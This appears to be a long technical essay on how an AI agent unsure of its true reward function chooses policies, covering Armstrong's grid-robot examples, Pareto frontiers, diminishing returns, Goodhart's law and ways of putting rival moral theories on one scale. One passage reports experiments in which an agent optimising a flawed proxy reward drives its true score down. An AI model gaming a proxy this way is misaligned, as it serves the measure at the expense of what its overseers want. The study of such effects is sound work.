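Armstrong adds two squares to the row. One, which we can call the left-leaning square, pays 0.7 a turn under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. The other, the right-leaning square, pays the reverse. The two functions are therefore no longer mutually exclusive. At a credence of 50.1% in the left-hand function, a turn on the left-leaning square is worth

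0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.6002,

compared with 0.501 for a turn at the left end. The robot should go to the left-leaning square and stay there, even though it still considers the left-hand function more likely and that function pays more at the left end.

If p is the credence in the left-hand function, a turn on the left-leaning square is worth 0.7p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.2p, and a turn at the left end is worth p. These are equal when 0.8p = 0.5, so the left end is better only when p is above 0.625. By symmetry, the right end is better than the right-leaning square only when p is below 0.375. Between these values, one of the new squares is best.

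The upper limit also follows from what the robot loses and gains by moving. If it moves from the left end to the left-leaning square, it loses 0.3 a turn under the left-hand function and gains 0.5 under the right-hand one. The move is worthwhile as long as the odds on the left-hand function, p/(1 − p), are below 0.5/0.3, which means a credence below 62.5%. A square that gave the same reward under both functions would beat both ends only if that reward were higher than the credence in the likelier function. At a credence of 50.1%, a reward of 0.51 would be enough, but at 90% it would have to be above 0.9, almost as much as each end gives under its own function.

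Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, warns that options like this may be too inefficient to use. In a comment under the post, Demski imagines an AI with 50% credence that it should make paperclips and 50% that it should make staples. It could make an object that works as both, but that object might have to be much larger than either, in which case the AI would make only paperclips or only staples. The hybrid counts under both reward functions, so if a paperclip and a staple need the same amount of material, it is worth making as long as it needs less than twice that amount, though a hybrid that efficient may not exist.

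A compromise can also be the best choice when many goals are possible. In Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), a robot crosses a room to reach a flag and loses 1 point for each turn it takes. Objects stand in the way, and the robot thinks that people care about one in six of them, with a penalty of 10 for crushing one that matters. The expected penalty for crushing an object is then 1.67 points, so avoiding one is worth a detour of one turn but not two. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected total of about −12.3. If the robot learns that people care about one object in three, the expected penalty doubles and the best route crushes only one. The robot becomes more careful even though the penalties haven't changed, because a longer route adds a small loss under every reward function but avoids a large one under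 some.

Armstrong describes the added squares as allowing gains from trade, which is true for some starting plans. If the robot chooses between the two ends by tossing a fair coin, it averages 0.5 a turn under each function. Dividing its time equally between the two new squares would raise this to 0.6 under each, ignoring travel. But if the robot initially plans to stay at the left end, moving to the left-leaning square lowers its reward under the left-hand function. The move still increases expected reward, which can rise even when reward under one function falls.

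### The frontier as a picture

Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its score per turn under the left-hand function on the horizontal axis and its score per turn under the right-hand function on the vertical axis. In the original row, the left end is the point (1, 0) and the right end is (0, 1). Lotteries between the two ends give the points on the straight line between them, and this line is the Pareto frontier.

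Policies with the same expected reward also lie on a straight line, with a slope of −p/(1 − p). The best policy is the last point of the achievable set that this line touches as it slides outwards without turning. When p is 50.1%, the line's slope is −1.004, slightly steeper than the frontier's slope of −1, so it touches last at the right end. If p falls just below one half, the line becomes slightly shallower than the frontier and touches last at the left end. The best policy therefore jumps from one extreme to the other as p crosses one half, however small the change in credence.

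Armstrong's added squares bend the frontier outwards. It runs from (1, 0) through (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) to (0, 1), and its three edges have slopes of −5/3, −1 and −3/5. The best policy changes only when the sliding line becomes parallel to one of these edges.

| Credence in the left-hand function | Best square | Left-hand score per turn | Right-hand score per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62.5% | Left end | 1 | 0 |
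| 50% to 62.5% | Left-leaning | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 37.5% to 50% | Right-leaning | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Below 37.5% | Right end | 0 | 1 |

A small error in the credences now matters much less. If the robot's credence in the left-hand function is 49.9% when it should be 50.1%, the left-hand score over 100 turns falls from 70 to 50. In the original row, the same error reduced the score from 100 to 0.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the frontier has corners and flat edges like these in a broad class of finite problems scored by long-run averages. They minimise costs, so their frontier is upside down compared with this one. The deterministic policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, and the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. The three-square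 robot does not quite fit their assumptions, because a policy of never moving leaves it wherever it started, so it has to choose between policies at random once, at the beginning. Its frontier still has corners and flat edges, and in any finite problem a "rounded" frontier really has several corners between its ends.

A frontier can also have an inward dent if lotteries are not allowed. Suppose the only added square pays 0.4 under both functions, and the robot must choose one square and stay there. No other square is at least as good under both functions, so this one is on the frontier. But it lies behind the straight line between the two ends, so the sliding line never touches it last at any credence. If lotteries are allowed, a fair coin toss between the ends pays 0.5 on average under each function, so the square drops off the frontier. Lotteries replace any such dent with a straight segment.

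Someone may prefer a compromise that no weighted sum of the rewards would rank first. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with three sites. Two sites each have a different mineral, and the third has smaller amounts of both. The third site may have too little of each to be the most valuable at any prices. If the owner still prefers it, perhaps because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, the owner is not maximising a weighted sum.

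Engineers often face the same choice. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compared several ways of choosing one design when designs are scored from 0 to 1 on two criteria, with lower scores better. On a dented frontier, weighted sums with weights from 1% to 99% chose only the designs at the two ends. The balanced design scored about 0.56 on both criteria, whereas tossing a coin between the two end designs would give an average score of 0.5 on each. But each end design has the worst possible score on one criterion. An engineer who will build only one aircraft can reasonably prefer the balanced design, and Frommann shows that other formulas can select it, such as one that mainly penalises the larger weighted score. An agent that accepts this reasoning about its goals gives up average reward under both functions to avoid a very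 bad result under one of them.

### Why a larger total does not help

Armstrong also gives an example in which adding squares lowers the robot's score under the less likely function. One new square gives a reward of 1.5 a turn under the left-hand function and −0.1 under the right-hand one, and the other gives the reverse. If the left-hand function has a probability of 50.1%, the expected reward per turn is 0.501 × 1.5 − 0.499 × 0.1, or about 0.702, on the first square and about 0.698 on the second. The robot therefore stays on the first, and its score under the right-hand function is lower than if it had never moved.

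Yet if the robot split its time equally between this grid's two new squares, it would average 0.7 a turn under each function, compared with 0.6 in the friendlier grid. It goes to one end because the frontier is a straight line from (1.5, −0.1) to (−0.1, 1.5). The even split is halfway along that line, and the end the robot chooses has an expected reward 0.0016 higher per turn.

The post originally attributed this to "negative-sum" interactions between the reward functions. In the comments, an anonymous reader pointed out that the total was larger in the supposedly worse example. Armstrong replied that whether an interaction is negative-sum depends on the default outcome it is compared with, and he took the default to be making no effort to raise or lower either score. The reader answered that the choice of default didn't affect the comparison. The rewards on one new square add up to 1.4 in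 the supposedly worse example and 1.2 in the other, and changing the default adds the same amount to both. Armstrong agreed that the wording was wrong and corrected the post, which now attributes the difference to the shape of the frontier.

The robot goes to one end because the frontier is straight. The reader's suggestion, that one function falls below the default, doesn't fully explain this, since the original row of three squares also leads to an extreme policy even though neither score can fall below zero. The negative reward only makes the losing function's score worse.

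The reader had also worried that limited resources would often set goals against each other. Armstrong noted that most of the economy produces mutual gains despite limited resources. He thought the real problem was antagonistic goals, such as maximising flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

Before the credences are known, this grid is better for both functions. With an even chance of being the favourite, each has an expected score of 0.7 a turn here and 0.6 in the friendlier grid. But a function's score also depends more on whether it turns out to be the favourite. It ends up with 1.5 or −0.1 here, compared with 0.7 or 0.5 in the friendlier grid.

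### Diminishing returns

So far, every turn on a square has earned the same reward. Armstrong also considers a version of the original row in which a square gives less reward the more often the robot has used it. After n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1, using the natural logarithm. (The formula is undefined for n = 0, so assume the first turn earns 1.) The reward per turn falls to 0.30 after ten turns and 0.13 after a thousand, but is still 0.07 after a million. Armstrong describes these returns as almost linear.

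The robot also discounts later rewards, by a factor γ per turn, which is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends each turn. Armstrong states that the best policy then returns to both ends infinitely often, for any γ below 1 and any credences above zero. To see why, suppose that the robot has spent n turns on the left and m on the right. Staying left for ever is worth at most

p / [(log n + 1)(1 − γ)],

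which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Crossing takes one turn in the middle, so it is worth at least γ(1 − p)/(log m + 1), and this does not change while the robot stays on the left. Crossing must therefore become the better choice eventually, and the same argument later brings the robot back. (Without discounting there is no best policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.)

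However, "infinitely often" can mean very rarely. If we ignore travel and discounting, a robot with 90% credence in the left-hand function first goes right when 0.9/(log n + 1) falls to 0.1, which is when log n = 8, or after about 2,980 turns. It then spends two turns on the right and does not return there until it has spent about 1.5 million turns on the left. At 99% credence, the first switch comes after roughly 4 × 10⁴² turns. If each turn had a 1% chance of ending the run, the chance of lasting even 2,980 turns would be about one in ten trillion. In practice, the robot may therefore never act on the less likely function, despite Armstrong's result.

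The result matters more when the credences are close. At 50.1%, the robot starts switching almost immediately and splits its time almost evenly for millions of turns. At 60%, it has spent about 1,650 turns on the left by the time it has spent 100 on the right, and the left's share keeps growing.

Returns that diminish faster lead to more equal sharing. With square-root returns, x turns on a square are worth √x in total, so it takes four times as many turns to double the score. With logarithmic returns the total is log x, and each doubling of the turns adds the same amount. (This is a much steeper decline than in Armstrong's example, where it is the inverse of the payment per turn that grows with the logarithm.)

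To find the best split, let x be the favoured goal's share of the turns and p the credence in it. At the best split, a little more time is worth the same on either square. With square-root returns this means

p/√x = (1 − p)/√(1 − x), so x/(1 − x) = [p/(1 − p)]².

With square-root returns, the two goals' turns are split in the ratio of the squared odds. At 60% credence the odds are 1.5 and their square is 2.25, so the favoured goal gets 2.25/3.25 of the turns, or 69%. With logarithmic returns, the favoured goal's share x satisfies p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), where p is the credence in that goal, so x = p and it gets 60%. With constant returns, it gets all the turns.

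| Credence in the favoured goal | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 100% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% |

With logarithmic returns, each goal gets a share of the turns equal to its credence. The Nash bargaining solution divides the turns the same way if credences serve as the parties' weights and each party gets nothing without a deal. Logarithmic returns are a strong assumption, though, because a goal that receives no turns scores minus infinity. Square-root returns avoid this penalty, but when one goal has 90% credence, the other gets only slightly more than 1% of the turns.

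Diminishing returns also round the frontier. With square-root returns and 100 turns, the squares of the two scores add up to 100, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle with a radius of 10. The sliding line now touches it at a point that moves smoothly as the credences change. If the credence in the left-hand function falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the left-hand score drops only from 7.09 to 7.06.

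A lottery is now much worse than an even split. Tossing a fair coin and then staying at one end gives each function an average of 5, whereas an even split gives each about 7.07. With constant returns and no crossing time, the two were equal. The same change undermines the argument that someone who cared about only one of the functions would accept a winner-takes-all policy before knowing the credences. If each function has an even chance of being the favourite, its expected score under that policy is 5, so someone who cared only about the right-hand function would reject the policy in favour of an even split.

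### Goodhart's law

Many people distrust any agent that pursues a goal single-mindedly, even when the goal seems reasonable. One reason is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate it with exam results, which usually reflect what students know. But students who care enough about their results may cheat, and then the results measure their knowledge less accurately.

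*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes weak cases, where pushing the measure ever higher leaves the real goal short of its maximum, from strong cases, where it drives the goal to its minimum. Armstrong's two grids differ in roughly this way. If the right-hand function turns out to be correct, the robot scores 0.5 a turn out of a possible 1 in the milder grid and the lowest possible score in the other.

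Armstrong argues that people fear extreme outcomes partly because of diminishing returns that they know about but leave out of their examples. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, though a linear scale might rank them equally. Armstrong expects that if two small changes to the world cancel out in value, making both a million times larger will usually leave the world much worse. Square-root returns have this effect. If 100 turns are split evenly between two equally weighted goals, moving one turn from one goal to the other lowers the total score by less than 0.001, but moving all 50 lowers it by more than 4.

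This explains much of the discomfort with the three-square robot, where nothing else is wrong, but it explains Goodhart's law less completely. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, an agent optimised an imperfect stand-in for the true reward function in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, its true score fell below an earlier peak as it optimised the stand-in harder. Both functions were linear in how often the agent visited each state, so diminishing returns cannot have caused the fall. Karwowski and colleagues attribute it to geometry, because the policy ends up at a different corner of the achievable set if the stand-in differs enough from the true function.

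Marklund and colleagues' argument depends on how little the agent knows about what people want, and it does not rely on diminishing returns either. In one of their examples, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the whole world.

Neither result contradicts Armstrong's full claim, because the agent in the experiments followed a single wrong reward function. Armstrong thinks there is little to fear if the agent averages over the possible reward functions, the right one is among them and is not unfairly penalised, all of them are on comparable scales, and any diminishing returns are stated. Stating diminishing returns is therefore only one of several conditions.

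One of Armstrong's earlier examples, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, shows why diminishing returns alone are not enough to make an agent compromise. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the remaining thousand, but not which 100. Spending 200 on a variable raises it to about 14, the square root of 200. If the agent's reward is the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and ignores the rest, despite the diminishing returns.

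The result changes if the reward is the average of all 105 variables that people care about. Each doubtful variable then has a one in ten chance of counting. If all variables take the same resources to raise, the best plan allocates about 67 units to each known variable and 0.67 to each doubtful one, so the doubtful variables together receive two-thirds of the budget. Armstrong also makes some variables take 40 times as many resources to raise, and the agent almost neglects them. To prevent this, Armstrong changes the reward to the lowest value among the 105. Once about 40 variables are this hard to raise, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, and the agent raises every variable to the same level. Armstrong conceded in the comments that the model does not cover adversaries or changes in what people value.

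Demski doubts that averaging over possible functions is safe, even when the true one is among them. If the true function has a weight below one half, the agent may sacrifice it completely to satisfy the others. Suppose an option gains 1 point under functions with a combined weight of 60% and loses 1 point under the true function, which has a weight of 40%. The agent takes the option because its expected gain is 0.2. Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the true function deducts 2 points instead of 1 for losing something essential, the same option has an expected loss of 0.2. Demski accepted that some further assumption is needed, but preferred to look for one in how the agent learns its candidate functions. Candidates that fit the same evidence should agree about many things, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while completely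 failing one.

Spreading resources also wastes some on goals that turn out not to matter. Commenting on *Defeating Goodhart*, Wei Dai warned that an AI that never resolved its uncertainty might waste resources on an astronomical scale. Armstrong was willing to accept the loss, particularly because human values seem to have diminishing returns to resources. The square-root case somewhat supports his view. At 60% credence the robot spends 31% of its turns on the less likely goal, but if the favoured goal is the right one, the robot scores only 17% below the maximum.

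A more practical difficulty is knowing how quickly returns diminish. An anonymous commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* argued that the exact shape of the returns curve may be hard to infer, and that assuming the wrong rate could cause slightly milder versions of the problems caused by ignoring diminishing returns altogether. The table shows what happens over 100 turns, at 60% credence, when x turns are actually worth √x but the robot assumes something else. In the second row, the robot assumes they are worth x⁰·⁹, which is close to constant returns.

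| Returns the robot assumes | Turns on the favoured goal | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 6.00 |
| Slightly diminishing (power of 0.9) | 98 | 6.47 |
| Square-root | 69 | 7.21 |
| Logarithmic | 60 | 7.18 |

The commenter seems to be right, since assuming slightly diminishing returns recovers less than half of what the robot loses by assuming constant returns. Assuming logarithmic returns loses almost no reward here, but if returns were actually constant, it would reduce the expected reward from 60 to 52.

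In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a 2021 follow-up, Armstrong argues that some errors matter much more than others. Variables can be tradeable, necessary for anything else to have value, or disastrous if they become negative. An agent that treats a necessary variable as tradeable may give it up entirely, whereas getting the numerical weights somewhat wrong usually has a small effect. Leaving out an important variable is still a serious error, whatever the shape of the returns. Sorting variables into these types is easier than inferring exact weights, but someone still has to know which ones are necessary.

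The agent also can't simply average over its guesses about the rate because, as the commenter pointed out, functions with slowly diminishing returns would probably dominate the average. In 100 turns, a goal with constant returns can score 100, while one with square-root returns can score only 10, so the first has ten times the influence at equal credence. Armstrong's answer was to rescale the functions, which requires a rule for comparing the value of a point under one function with that of a point under another.

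## Putting rival goals on one scale

An agent that is unsure which of two goals is right cannot weigh them until both are on the same scale. Suppose the three-square robot has 60% credence in the left-hand function and 40% in the right-hand one. If each function gives 1 point a turn on its own square, a turn on the left is worth 0.6 expected points and a turn on the right 0.4, so the robot goes left. Doubling the right-hand function, so that it gives 2 points a turn, does not change how it ranks policies and lotteries, so it still expresses the same goal. But a turn on the right is now worth 0.8, and the robot goes right. If p is the robot's credence in the left-hand function, the two ends now tie when p = 2(1 − p), so the credence at which the robot switches has moved from one half to two thirds.

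Adding a constant to a reward function does not change how the policies rank. If the right-hand function gave 5 extra points every turn, wherever the robot stood, all policies would gain equally. Preferences determine neither the zero point nor the unit of a utility function, but only the unit affects which policy has the highest credence-weighted sum.

A reader of *When Goodharting is optimal* noted that rescaling a function has the same effect on the best policy as changing the credence in it. Doubling the right-hand function makes the weights 0.6 and 0.8, so the robot acts as if its credence in the left-hand function were 43% instead of 60%. Better evidence about which function is right would not correct a scaling mistake, because evidence changes the credences and not the units.

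The choice of unit can matter much more for moral theories. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong considers someone who mostly believes in average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, but has a little credence in total utilitarianism. Say the credences are 99% and 1%. In an empty universe, this person can create one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. The first option has an expected value of 10 and the second 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the choice follows total utilitarianism despite its 1% credence. Armstrong adds an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people that factor is about 10³⁰¹⁰, which hardly any credence is small enough to offset.

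This calculation assumes that the average and total views agree about worlds with one person in them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that one could instead assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. Average utilitarianism would then decide almost every real choice, even for someone who thought it unlikely to be right.

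### Easy goals attract the effort

The bias towards goals that are easy to satisfy can work against the goal people really want. Armstrong contrasts giving people flourishing lives, which is hard, with raising a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives", which may be easy. If the agent can score at most 10 under the first goal and 100 under the second, and can only pursue one, it will pursue the second whenever its credence in that goal is above about 9%.

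Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for something of uncertain value is often the one who overestimated it most. Suppose an agent has twenty equally likely candidate functions and can pursue only one. The best scores it can reach under them follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The highest of the twenty will be about 156 on average, and the agent will put all its effort into that function. With a hundred candidates, the highest will be about 175. The right function can lose out even if it isn't unusually hard to satisfy, because some of the many other candidates will be unusually easy.

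Armstrong says that normalisation, or rescaling the functions, removes this problem entirely, although every standard method introduces small distortions. But these distortions can be large, since the choice of method can determine the decision.

### Equal range and equal variance

The simplest method is to equalise the range, the gap between the best and worst available scores. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories. Another method is to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The agent divides each function's scores by their range, or by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), then takes the credence-weighted sum. Either method undoes the doubling of the robot's right-hand function and moves the switching point back to one half.

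Armstrong worked with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill to find the best such rule. They required a rule that depends only on the scores of the available options, changes continuously with those scores, scales each function separately, and ignores how the options are labelled. Several rules meet these conditions, so they looked at further properties. The table combines results from Armstrong's summary and a companion post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*.

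| What the rule equalises | Treats a goal and its opposite alike | Ignores duplicate options | Ignores irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best score minus mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean score minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Average gap between two options | Yes | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |

The last column is about details that don't matter under any of the functions, such as whether the light from a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer. An agent that will see the star can make one plan for red and another for blue, which multiplies its possible policies. Most of the new policies mix good plans with bad ones, so if the two colours are equally likely, the variance from this part of the agent's future is halved, while the variance from other parts stays the same. A function with most of its stakes in this part then gets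 more weight, because its scores are divided by a smaller number. The range stays the same, because the best policy follows the best plan under both colours. Armstrong considers this a big worry about variance, since nobody can list every irrelevant detail.

Equal range is therefore the only rule in the table with all three properties, although Armstrong calls it the dumbest. He prefers to equalise the gap between the best score and the mean. This gap is how much an agent can gain by following the best policy instead of a random one, so it is also the value to the agent of learning its own goal if it would otherwise have to act at random.

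MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject equal range because it ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine a woman with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Equal range makes the difference between lying and not lying under the absolutist theory as large as the difference between the best and worst outcomes under utilitarianism. Under equal range, she should therefore let her family die, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

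They argue for equalising variance from a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. A theory that scores all options the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such "flat" theory. If the scores are treated as coordinates of a point, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances have equal variance. If distance is instead the largest gap on any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalising range. Their second argument is based on the effect of slightly increasing the credence in a theory. Equalising the chance that this increase changes the decision leads to the fourth rule in the table, while equalising the expected improvement by the theory's own measure leads to equal variance.

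They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure, so the first argument mostly shows that variance is a natural choice. They also raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If little is at stake under some theory, a fair method should perhaps reflect that. This objection is strong when there is a fact about how two theories compare. When there is none, the agent still has to choose a common unit, and giving each theory equal say is a reasonable way to choose it.

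A commenter on Armstrong's summary suggested using the value of one extra dollar as the unit, so that an agent's behaviour would not depend on remote best and worst cases. The commenter then found a flaw, which appears when a goal has logarithmic returns to money. The less the agent spends on such a goal, the more an extra dollar achieves, so the agent has to scale the goal down to keep a dollar's value equal across goals. The goal then has less weight and gets even less money, until it gets none.

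### How a hopeless option can change the choice

Armstrong gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives because it conflicts with ignoring labels. This condition, which many people would accept, says that taking away an option nobody would choose should not affect the choice among the rest. Suppose two functions have equal credence. One ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, and the other ranks them y, z, x. With only x and y available, each function favours a different option, and swapping the labels merely swaps the functions, so the result must be a tie. The same is true of x and z. If the third option never matters, x is exactly as good as both y and z, which makes y and z equally good even though both functions rank y above z.

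A reader of Armstrong's account accepted the proof but preferred to keep independence and drop the condition about labels. Real policies have internal structure, such as what the agent does after each observation, and arbitrary relabelling does not preserve it. The reader also worried that someone could rig the result by listing impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad under one theory and nearly neutral under another.

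*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example of how this can happen. Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has applications to give cash to poor communities, distribute leaflets promoting veganism, eradicate a local disease that also harms some animals, and conduct migraine research that injects rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The last two columns show the summed scores after dividing each score by the range of its theory's scores, assuming equal credence in the two theories.

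| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score | Sum without the rat research | Sum with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | −0.71 |

Without the rat research, both ranges are 10, and disease eradication ranks first. With it, the all-species range grows to 70 while the humans-only range stays at 10, and the cash transfers rank first. Choosing cash over disease eradication loses 5 points under the all-species theory and gains 1 under the humans-only theory. The loss outweighs the gain until the all-species range passes 50. Any fourth application therefore reverses the choice if it scores below −30 under the all-species theory and stays within the humans-only range.

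Equal variance gives the same reversal, by a narrow margin. It is also sensitive to duplicate options. If the cash-transfer charity submitted its application four times and each copy counted as a separate option, disease eradication would win again.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose measuring spread only along the Pareto frontier. The rat research is worse than cash transfers under both theories, so it is excluded and both ranges are 10 again. Disease eradication then wins whether or not anyone submits the rat research application.

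Another remedy, preferred by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, is to set the scale once, across all the decisions an agent might face. A choice about lying can then be a minor matter under one theory and a grave one under another. This also avoids the cycles that can arise when the scale is reset for each decision. Suppose theories with credences of 40%, 30% and 30% rank three options C-B-A, A-C-B and B-A-C. When only two options are available, any rule that resets the scale amounts to a vote weighted by credence. B then beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40. But a scale set across all decisions is hard to use, because the agent needs to know roughly where its present options fall among all the options it might ever have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that this wider set will contain hopeless options too, and they should not affect the scale either.

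### Agents trained under several moral theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested some of these ideas on simulated agents that learned from rewards. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. In the simplest, a trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. The utilitarian reward was minus the number of people harmed. The deontological reward, which penalised only harm that the agent caused, was −1 for diverting the trolley. A "boosted" version of the deontological reward represented the same preferences but gave −10 for diverting it.

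With five people on the track, diverting the trolley gains 4 points under utilitarianism. An agent that adds up credence-weighted rewards will divert it unless its credence in deontology is above 80%. With deontology's boosted reward, that threshold falls to 29%. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its rewards. They call this proportional say, and they tried two ways of achieving it.

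One method, Nash voting, trains a separate sub-agent for each theory and gives each the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions. A sub-agent's votes count in proportion to the credence in its theory. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track, because neither sub-agent had any reason to save votes. When a second problem with unknown stakes followed, the sub-agents saved some votes if the first problem mattered less. But in a version with a middle option, Nash voting almost never chose it.

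In the second method, variance voting, the sub-agents cannot vote tactically. Each theory's votes are calculated by taking its expected future scores, subtracting their mean, and dividing by a standard deviation averaged over the situations the agent meets. The boosted reward did not affect this method, which chose the middle option when the credences were fairly close.

Variance voting had the same weakness as in the grant example. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases it stopped diverting the trolley once that action was available. For a single decision with five people on the track, the two theories' votes on whether to divert the trolley are equally strong without doomsday. Adding doomsday makes the deontological vote nearly eight times as strong as the utilitarian one.

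Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy of excluding options that are off the Pareto frontier works only if no theory with any credence favours the option to be excluded. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a third theory that favoured doomsday, even with very little credence, would bring it back. Similarly, if Abdullah had 0.1% credence in a theory that ranked the rat research first, the research would be on the frontier, and the cash transfers would win again.

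Later authors have questioned whether a common scale is the right aim. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining method that distributes resources according to credence. The Nash bargaining solution needs no common unit, because multiplying one party's gains by a constant does not change which outcome has the highest product of the parties' gains.

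In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) keep the weighted sum but let the credences vary by action. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either a patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism, but only for saving the insulin. They prove that a broad class of methods can then choose an action that is worse under every theory. For example, suppose action A scores 10 under one theory and 2 under another, and action B scores 9 and 1. If the credence in the first theory is 10% for A and 50% for B, the weighted sum is 2.8 for A and 5 for B.

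Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. But varying the credences also makes the scaling problem worse, because the zero point now matters as well as the unit. Lowering all of the first theory's scores by 8 points would not change its preferences, but it would make A worth 2 and B only 1. The robot could avoid this problem by keeping one credence per theory and including its doubts about the insulin in the utilitarian estimate of how many lives each action would save.

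## How bargains between agents relate to one agent's uncertainty

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence and, through it, the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so a fight has an expected value of 50 for each.

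The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. The ecologists would keep some of every species. If each side values this arrangement at 60, each gains 10 over fighting, their disagreement point.

Both sides gain from compromise because they have diminishing returns to control and can satisfy their most important concerns first. Tomasik describes an agent that would rather fight because it values a happy brain by the square of its size. An even chance of using all the available matter M is worth M²/2 to this agent, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4. With constant returns and mutually exclusive goals, the parties are indifferent between fighting and compromising. For example, a paperclip maximiser with a two-thirds chance of winning values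 that chance as much as a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources.

But even parties with constant returns can gain if different resources suit different goals. Tomasik suggests that a paperclip maximiser would want planets for their metal, while an agent that wants happy simulated minds would want stars for their energy. Suppose a planet can yield 3 points of paperclips or 1 point of happy minds, and a star can yield 1 point of paperclips or 3 points of happy minds. If the parties fight over one planet and one star, with even odds of winning both, each expects half of 4 points, or 2. If the paperclip maximiser takes the planet and the other agent takes the star, each gets 3. A single agent that was unsure which of these two goals was right would make the same division, as long as its credence in each was between 25% and 75%.

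### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The general link between bargains and uncertainty starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which Mongin (1994) states compactly. Suppose that several people, and an observer who ranks options on their behalf, all follow expected-utility theory. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever all the people are. Then the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant:

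u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The indifference condition means that the observer's value for an option can depend only on the list of the people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two options averages their lists, and it also averages the observer's two values because the observer follows expected-utility theory. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Some weights could be negative unless the observer must also prefer whatever everyone prefers.

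Critics have objected that the weights mean little by themselves because they cannot be separated from the people's utilities, as Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains. Doubling Alice's utility function and halving her weight, for example, leaves the weighted sum unchanged. An uncertain agent has a similar problem, but its credences have a meaning of their own, so it only has to settle the units of its reward functions.

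### Two principals and one uncertain agent

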